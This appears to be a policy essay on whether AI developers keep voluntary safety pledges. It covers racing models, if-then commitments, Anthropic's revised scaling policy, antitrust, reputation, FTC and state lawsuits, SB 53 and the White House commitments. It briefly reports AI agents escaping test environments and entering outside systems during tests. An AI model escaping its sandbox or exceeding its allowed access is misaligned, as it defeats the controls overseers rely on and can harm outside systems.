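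Some people in the industry doubt that developers face a dilemma. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the news, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. If he is right, developers profit more by being careful and don't need a pledge. The summary also reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments. Careful firms have accidents too, but so many failures at once suggest that the natural incentives were too weak.

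The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have studied what happens when developers can choose whether to make a binding pledge. In their models, many developers race for a large prize. Skipping safety measures makes a developer faster and saves it money, but risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. Over time, developers copy the strategies of those that do better. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han's team found that whether such a race needs regulation depends on how soon someone can win it and how great the risk is. When the risk is low, society may gain more from speed than from caution.

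*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022) compares two ways of punishing carelessness. Punishing every careless developer could hold back innovation when the risk was low. Letting developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement, and punishing only those who signed and then broke it, produced socially beneficial results in every kind of short race modeled. That result depends on the punishment, which most AI pledges lack. The model also assumes a large group of firms that imitate successful strategies, which only roughly matches an industry led by a handful of companies.

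### If-then commitments

Developers can also make a pledge easier to keep by limiting when it applies. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop this approach in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

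Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The commitment applies if the model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

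The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It must also secure the model's weights well enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests show a model is approaching the limit.

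Nobody can directly test whether a model can help novices build weapons, because that would mean asking novices to build them. Researchers could ask people to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute. They could also have a human expert play the model in an online chat, to learn at which steps advice helps most. But most developers use quicker tests, such as biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore suggests making the safeguards compulsory before a model clearly has the ability.

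An if-then commitment can appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities will arrive next year will expect strong safeguards then, while someone who thinks they will never arrive will expect the developer to do little more than run tests. The commitment also gives engineers a target by specifying the safeguards they need before they can release a more capable model.

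Even with the commitment, a developer that reaches the limit first may have to stop while a rival without such a policy continues. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would let a developer stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. The clause protects a careful developer from the result worth 1 point in the table. But the developer itself decides when the clause applies, and it gains by deciding that its rivals are careless.

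### Clauses about less careful rivals

Anthropic included a narrow clause of this kind in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the safety framework it published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was so reckless that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless someone stopped it. In the policy's second version, in October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

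OpenAI added its own clause when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. The company said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

The full text of the framework is stricter than that sentence suggests. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done, and only if it judges that lowering them will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information as evidence that they are. Anthropic's clause could apply earlier, when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold.

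These conditions prevent OpenAI from using the clause quietly, but they let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Suppose several developers with this clause have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and another firm releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. The others could then lower theirs to 4 and still be more protective than that firm. They would have to argue that this added little risk, which would get easier as more developers lowered their safeguards, because the world would already be more dangerous.

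### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the promise to pause. The table compares version 2.2 (2025) with version 3.0 (2026). ASL-3 is the company's name for a set of safeguards against misuse and theft.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Separate company plans and recommendations for the whole industry, with the statement that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
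| If safeguards are not ready | For a model that needs stronger security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | A delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| If a rival is careless | A footnote says Anthropic might lower its required safeguards, and would then admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Anthropic need not match its recommendations for the industry |
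| Future goals | Stronger safeguards before a model passes the next threshold | A published roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Williams and Freund note that "highly capable" is a very high bar, since it means a model that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

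The first promise resembles the result in *Racing to the precipice*, where a leader can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead. The second is a conditional pledge. But Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when pledges are hardest to keep. It also acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in. The embedded evaluators that it and OpenAI later accepted could supply some of that information. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has the appendix on competitors.

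Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons in its announcement. First, the company often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well on quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement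 alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that meeting its highest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous. If such a finding could force a pause, the people interpreting the tests had a reason to look for a milder conclusion. Without the pause, they may find it easier to report danger honestly, though the report has less effect on what the company does.

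### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise that people had relied on. Some reported that its employees had presented the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. They had good reason to think it was binding, because Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" in the first version and applied this to building larger models whenever its safety procedures fell behind.

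Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the rewriting, replied that unilateral pauses had never been the main purpose of the policies, which were meant to let companies try out safeguards and build agreement that governments could turn into law. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. Karnofsky has a personal interest in the company because he is married to its president, but his earlier writing supports his account of his own views. In the 2024 primer he wrote that people should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the scheme would need regulation.

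His reply is less convincing as a defence of Anthropic. The policy stated the promise on its first page but put the main exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. The footnote also does not cover Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop the general promise. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards in response to a particular rival's dangerous conduct, and no rival had yet created that situation. Anthropic's right to revise the policy does cover the decision, but a promise that the company can withdraw at any time gives others little assurance.

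The change also reversed Anthropic's default. As Williams and Freund explain, the company used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if competitors did less. It now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters when developers cannot observe one another well, because the old policy required Anthropic to stay careful when it was unsure about its rivals, while the new one allows it to go ahead.

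Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they considered it better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their policies without offering anything in return. A pause would have required a sacrifice, which would have signalled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and they doubt that a report admitting an unacceptable risk would cause the same alarm.

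The old policy had some effect before Anthropic changed it. By the company's account, needing to comply led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological requests, and it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks. These results fit the game fairly well, because Anthropic says it could adopt these safeguards at reasonable cost without waiting for its rivals, and it abandoned the promise when it expected the next ones to cost much more.

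### The antitrust objection

If competition makes it too hard for any one developer to be careful, rivals could agree to take the same precautions. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models can look like a cartel's agreement to limit supply.

An agreement between rivals can break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that such bidding would lead to poor and dangerous work, but the Court held that they could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. An agreement on how to test models would probably be easier to defend than one on when to release them,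 because the developers could still compete on everything else.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Ferguson warned that this could be seen as "moat digging", meaning that leading companies would be shielding themselves from new competitors.

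In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made the harsher accusation that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written for their own benefit. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempted smaller companies from its main requirements.

Ferguson and Sacks have reason to be wary, because safety rules can favour large firms even if nobody intends it. A team of evaluators that costs $10 million a year is a minor expense for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but would use up all the revenue of a company that earns $10 million. Companies have also been accused of cooperating to avoid improvement. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls under cover of a joint research programme. The carmakers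 settled without admitting the conspiracy.

If only the leading developers slowed down, smaller ones would have time to catch up, so a joint slowdown would not shield the leaders from competition as a costly safety rule could. The leaders could still benefit by saving some of the billions they spend to keep pace with one another. To limit the risk that they coordinate for their own gain, an antitrust waiver could cover only safety standards, exclude prices and customers, and let officials attend the meetings. The waiver would also have to be clear enough to survive a change of government, because threats of antitrust action have helped to break up joint pledges in finance and farming.

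Developers can avoid some of the legal risk by making separate conditional pledges, as Anthropic does in its appendix on competitors. Each company states publicly what it will do if others are careful, without making an agreement with them. Developers still need a lawful way to observe one another to keep such pledges. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses. These tests would help each company judge the other's products, but they wouldn't cover models used only internally, which may give a company its greatest advantage in the race.

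## What does a developer lose by breaking a pledge?

A developer that breaks a pledge may lose customers, staff or investors, and may face a fine or a lawsuit. Few AI pledges include their own penalty, so most deter breaches only if other people react. The table lists who could punish a developer and what they would need to know first.

| Who | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
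| Customers | Buy from a rival | That the developer broke its word, and that a rival with a similar product behaves better |
| Employees | Protest, resign or report the breach | What the company does internally, which some of them see directly |
| Investors | Sell their shares or sue | That the breach will cost the company money |
| Partners, such as cloud providers | End a contract or attach conditions to it | That the breach violates the contract or endangers their own business |
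| Officials | Investigate, seek a fine or write a stricter law | Which law covers the promise, and what evidence would convince a court |

Employees often learn of a breach first, but many own shares that would lose value if the public heard of it. Investors have unusually little power over some AI companies. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Ordinary shareholders who object to a broken pledge can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders.

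### When the loss is large enough

Suppose a developer could gain $500 million by skipping tests it has promised to run, but would lose $600 million in business and goodwill if people found out. If it cares only about money, it runs the tests when the expected loss (the chance of detection times the loss from being caught) is greater than the gain. With a 90% chance of detection, the expected loss is $540 million, so it runs the tests. With a 30% chance, the expected loss is $180 million, so it skips them. The loss from being caught would then have to exceed about $1.67 billion to deter it.

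The developer can also announce that it is dropping the pledge. This makes it look less deceitful than a secret breach would, so it may lose only $200 million. It would then be $300 million better off than if it had kept the pledge. A high chance of detection can therefore stop secret breaches without leading to more tests. Google openly withdrew a promise about weapons, and Anthropic openly withdrew one about pausing.

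Withdrawals can also be easy to miss. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic dropped an early promise to define its next safety level by a certain point and did not note the change in its main version history. Readers could find the change only in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

### Broken promises and silence

A company that breaks a promise may be judged more harshly than one that never made it. The best-known evidence comes from studies of individuals. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) found that condemning a wrong makes people seem more moral, and does so more convincingly than directly claiming to behave well. People judged those who condemned a wrong and then committed it more harshly than those who had directly lied about their own morality. Jordan and colleagues argue that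 people dislike hypocrites because they signal falsely about themselves.

They also tested "honest" hypocrites, who condemned a wrong but admitted that they committed it too. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that people judged them no worse than wrongdoers who kept quiet. This may partly explain why a company would rather withdraw a pledge than be caught breaking it. But these experiments tested people who condemned others, and most AI pledges only describe what a company will do itself. The experiments apply most closely to a developer that calls its rivals reckless and then does the same things.

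Research on companies suggests the same. In a 2009 study by Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz, people found a company more hypocritical if it announced high standards before its misconduct than if it did so afterwards. Abstract wording could weaken this impression. Jay Janney and Steve Gove studied how share prices reacted when American companies revealed they had backdated executives' stock options. A general reputation for social responsibility partly protected a company, but a reputation for good governance, which the backdating contradicted, made investors' reaction worse. By analogy, a developer known for safety would lose more from a safety breach than from a copyright dispute.

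A company that tries to protect itself by stating the exceptions in advance can lose approval too. Emma Levine and her co-authors studied people who admitted that lying is sometimes acceptable. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they conclude that hypocrisy hurts a person's social standing, but admitting moral nuance hurts it more. If the public judges companies the same way, a company will win more approval by promising "we will always pause" than "we will pause unless a rival is about to overtake us", even if it is likely to break the simpler promise.

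### Rivals can pay for the breach

A company that breaks a pledge may not bear the whole loss. In 2002 Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described a "reputation commons", in which outsiders cannot tell an industry's firms apart and so judge them together. Suppose one of five developers gains $500 million by breaking its pledge, and the breach costs the five a total of $600 million in lost trust, split equally. The developer that broke its pledge loses only $120 million, so even certain detection would not deter it. The other four lose $480 million between them, although they kept their pledges.

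Barnett and King tested the idea in 2008 using share prices from the American chemical industry. They found that one firm's error could harm other firms, and that this harm shrank after the industry set up a self-regulation programme. Shared blame therefore gives careful firms a reason to organise a pledge, but a pledge that protects every member's reputation also benefits careless firms.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a serious incident with any advanced AI could damage the industry's reputation and Anthropic's own business, even if its own models caused no harm (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, calls an industry's reputation a "weak link" good, meaning that it depends mostly on the worst firm.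 A careful developer can press careless rivals to improve or help the public distinguish it from them, for example through published test results.

Firms that share a reputation can have a stronger incentive to invest in quality than a firm on its own, even though each is tempted to rely on the others' efforts. Neeman, Ory and Yu (2016), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, showed this in a model of firms that sell under one brand. It can happen, for instance, when quality control is the main concern and the group starts with a poor reputation. AI developers sell under separate names, so the result applies to them only as far as the public judges them as a group.

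### Has any AI developer lost business?

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has measurably lost business over a broken or abandoned pledge. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue, according to The Tech Portal.

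Some customers may still have left. Demand for AI grew so quickly that new business would have hidden their departure, and Anthropic might have grown even faster if it had kept the promise. Growth did slow in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* suggests that the causes were stronger rival models, problems with data retention and possibly the season.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. On 4 February 2025, Google removed its clause on weapons and its parent company, Alphabet, published its annual results. Alphabet's shares fell about 7% the next day, but analysts blamed slower growth in cloud computing and heavy spending plans. Someone with a developer's sales records could learn more by checking whether clients who had asked about a safety policy were more likely to leave after the company weakened it.

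Staff losses are easier to see. Jan Leike led a safety team to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had come to put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. Even in such a clear case, nobody outside OpenAI knows how much his departure harmed the company.

### When a promise becomes a deceptive statement

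Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Since 1983, the FTC's policy has been to treat a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. So a company that advertises a voluntary pledge and then does something else may be breaking the law.

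The Student Privacy Pledge relied on this rule. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum and a software industry association launched it in 2014 for companies that handle schoolchildren's data. Signers promised, among other things, not to sell pupils' personal information or use it to target advertising. More than 400 companies eventually signed, and the organisers stressed that the FTC could take a signer to court for breaking the pledge.

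In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleged in a complaint to the FTC that Google, a signer, collected pupils' browsing histories by default on laptops it supplied to schools. The Future of Privacy Forum defended Google's practices, and the FTC took no public action. In 2022 the Forum removed a signer for the first time, Illuminate Education, after a hacker stole millions of pupils' records from the company. The Forum also referred Illuminate to the FTC and to California's attorney general. Three states later obtained $5.1 million from Illuminate. In December 2025, more than three years after the referral, the FTC proposed an order that required better security but no payment.

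The Forum retired the pledge in 2025. By then most states had passed privacy laws for pupils' data, so companies still had legal duties after the pledge ended. Ending a promise does not free a company to misuse data it collected while the promise was in force. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course *Hooked on Phonics*, of acting unfairly by loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it already had.

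Section 5 suits AI safety pledges less well because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Parents and schools care directly about what a company does with pupils' data, but a promise to keep a model from helping terrorists mostly protects people who never buy the product. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because the FTC said it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

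### The FTC's 2026 inquiry and the states' lawsuits

On 30 September 2026, a senior FTC official confirmed an inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies demands of more than 50 pages each. The FTC wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

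The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The agency used civil investigative demands. Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) explains that these are for investigating whether particular conduct is unfair or deceptive, not for studying a market. But the FTC has not said publicly that it is examining any particular pledge. The incidents, in which AI agents entered outside systems during tests, could support an unfairness case even if no company broke a promise.

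On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, but by early November it had announced no action against either company. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) adds that Anthropic told investors the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. If an inquiry does force such changes, a developer could lose control over some design choices, which may hurt it more than a fine would.

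Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled consumers about the safety of ChatGPT. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Florida had sued in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation on grounds that include fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI says it continues to improve its safeguards, and the courts have not yet decided whether it misled anyone. Because penalties can apply to each violation, they could be very large for a product with millions of users.

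Individuals may also be able to sue. Under a long-standing rule, someone who voluntarily takes on protecting others must use reasonable care, and can owe damages if people suffer physical harm because they relied on that protection. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim, called negligent undertaking, alongside claims about ChatGPT's design. A developer that promised to monitor for dangerous use and then stopped might face the same claim.

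### What a listed company risks

Shareholders of a publicly traded company can also sue it over a false statement. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, they must prove that the statement mattered to investors, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money because of it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of newly issued shares generally do not have to prove that the company knew an important statement in its prospectus was false.

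In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the Brazilian mining company Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly through its sustainability reports. One dam had collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023. The case shows that voluntary safety reports can create liability, but the accusation came only after the disaster.

On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would train and release models only as fast as it could be confident of their safety (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If Anthropic later rushed out a model, investors claiming fraud would still have to show that the promise was misleading when he made it, for example because the company had already decided to put its release date first.

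Anthropic seems to have promised less in the prospectus, where legal liability is greatest. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does.

Investors can recover only what they lost, so securities law protects the public only when investors and the public have the same interests. If a developer skips promised tests, releases its model early and makes more money, its shareholders have nothing to sue over unless an accident or investigation later pushes the share price down.

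### Laws that turn pledges into duties

Lawmakers can avoid some of these difficulties by making companies write a pledge and keep it. California did this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks.

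Under SB 53, the developer still decides most of what its framework promises, and it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore deters secret breaches more than open withdrawals. It also protects certain employees who report dangers, which makes breaches more likely to be detected.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for the largest companies. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The publicity and legal trouble that an official finding would bring probably deter companies more than the fine does.

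The first known accusation of breaking SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, Fortune (2026) reports.

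Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but no outcome of the complaint has become public. The dispute shows how a developer can benefit from its own unclear drafting even when a law makes the document binding.

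A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law covers. In its summary of voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) lists both the "Frontier Compliance Framework" that it published to meet SB 53 and its older *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it kept as a voluntary policy. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the older policy, California would have a weaker case, although the ban on false statements might still apply.

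The European Union gives companies less freedom over what they promise. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must show another way that they obey the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

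That chapter requires developers of the riskiest models to adopt a safety framework, as many had already done voluntarily, but it also specifies what the framework must cover. The law allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic had about $35 billion in revenue in the year to September 2026, so its maximum fine would be over $1 billion. Under the reputation rule, a fine that large could deter a breach worth $500 million to the company, even with a 50% chance of detection.

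### Pledges that prevent laws and pledges that prepare them

Companies may sign pledges to avoid such laws. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, campaigners have to spend money and effort to get a law passed, so companies can prevent the law by improving just enough that campaigning for it is no longer worthwhile.

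Suppose a law would give the public benefits worth 100, but campaigners would have to spend 40 to win it. If companies voluntarily take steps worth 61, the law would add only 39, so campaigners give up. The public ends up with 61, slightly more than the 60 it would have gained from the law after the cost of the campaign. The companies also benefit, because they do less than the law would have required.

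Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support in data on American factories. Toxic emissions fell faster in states with more members of environmental groups and higher initial emissions, where the threat of regulation was presumably greater. Their result does not justify empty pledges, because if companies promise steps worth 61 but deliver steps worth 10, and campaigners cannot tell, the public loses most of what the law would have provided.

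Pledges can also make a law easier to write. Before SB 53, several developers had spent two years trying out safety frameworks, so California lawmakers could require something companies had already shown to be possible. Companies that already follow a practice have less reason to oppose a law requiring it, and may welcome one that forces their rivals to do the same.

Both processes may have occurred in AI. The pledges did not stop California or the European Union from legislating, but they may have influenced how strict the laws were. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which the industry had opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that largely requires what leading developers already did. Nobody knows whether California would have passed a stricter law, or none, if developers had never published frameworks. At the federal level, companies signed the voluntary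 White House accord in September 2026, as calls for regulation grew.

### Why liability rewards vague promises

A precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. In 2017 a US appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had publicly supported the company's code of ethics and then resigned over violations of its standards of conduct. The court held that such a code is aspirational, and that investors could not take it as a guarantee that everyone obeyed it. A court would probably treat "We are committed to responsible AI" the same way, but it could check whether a developer had kept the promise "We will run these four tests before every release."

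Laws against false claims can protect the public, but they can also lead companies to withhold accurate information. In 2002 California's highest court ruled that Nike could face a false-advertising case over public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike then decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for that year. It later settled for $1.5 million, before any court had decided whether its statements were false.

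Warnings are legally safer than promises, because a company that warned investors about a risk is harder to sue when something goes wrong. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News. But The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that a frank account of the dangers would give plaintiffs' lawyers a written admission that the product might be catastrophic.

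Lawmakers can reduce the advantage of vagueness by requiring specific promises from every developer, as the European code partly does. They can also protect developers who make honest mistakes. SB 53, for example, does not punish a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Customers can ask for specific terms in their contracts, which a court can enforce even if the company would never have made the same promise in a public pledge.

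## Have AI developers kept their pledges?

Vague wording protects a developer in court but makes it hard for others to judge whether the developer kept its promise. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they examined the eight commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Their study, the fullest measurement of an AI pledge so far, found public evidence that companies had done, on average, about half of what they promised.

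### The White House commitments

Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions, using only documents that the company had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 363. The whole team then settled the disagreements by discussion. Ambiguous wording in the commitments had caused many of them.

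OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score was 53% in one version of the paper and 52% in the abstract Wang and colleagues published in October 2025.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they generate neither |
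| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | All 16 companies described what their models can do |
| Researching risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven companies showed internal testing and eight showed external testing, but only two covered every risk named in the text |
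| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The two averages for securing model weights come from an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract gives 17%, and Wang and colleagues list 11 companies with a score of zero. But in their detailed results, one of the 11, Palantir, has full marks, which raises the average to 23%.

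Some of the companies that scored zero may protect their weights well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that for each security item, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more.

The scores can also be too generous, because weak and strong efforts earn the same point on a yes-or-no question. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation.

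Bug bounties are another example. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked developers' safety work. He said the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. The promise was so vague that these programmes arguably still complied. He also said OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, who looked at documents up to five months later, gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for this commitment. The companies may have improved their programmes by then, or the researchers' questions may not have covered the exclusions.

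OpenAI also got full marks for red-teaming. But according to a Washington Post article that Transformer cites, the company rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week in 2024, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI could do this and still keep its word, because it had promised to test its models but not for how long.

It is even harder to tell whether the commitments caused any of this conduct. All 16 companies published what their models can do, but they would have done so anyway, because describing a product's abilities is advertising. The pledge is more likely to have influenced the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed the next year to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to their models. But the institute was new, and the companies might have welcomed its tests without the pledge.

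### Marks on AI-generated images and sound

The clearest design promise in the White House commitments is to mark AI-generated content. It covers only audio and visual content, and half of the 16 companies have no model that produces either. Wang and colleagues gave those companies full scores by default. The other eight averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six got full scores, Stability AI lost a point for audio, and Apple scored zero.

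The six companies with full marks all belong to the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that writes a common standard for labels recording how a file was made and edited. The standard probably made the promise easier to keep, since no company had to invent a label or persuade others to read it. The coalition began work in 2021, so some of these companies would probably have labelled their images without the pledge.

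Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had a system of marks, but did not test whether the marks survive. A label of this kind is metadata, information stored alongside the picture, and anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year of a child-safety pledge, warns that simple metadata is too easy to strip and reports that almost no open-source models come with marks of origin. This gap is serious because people who want to deceive others can choose an open-source model.

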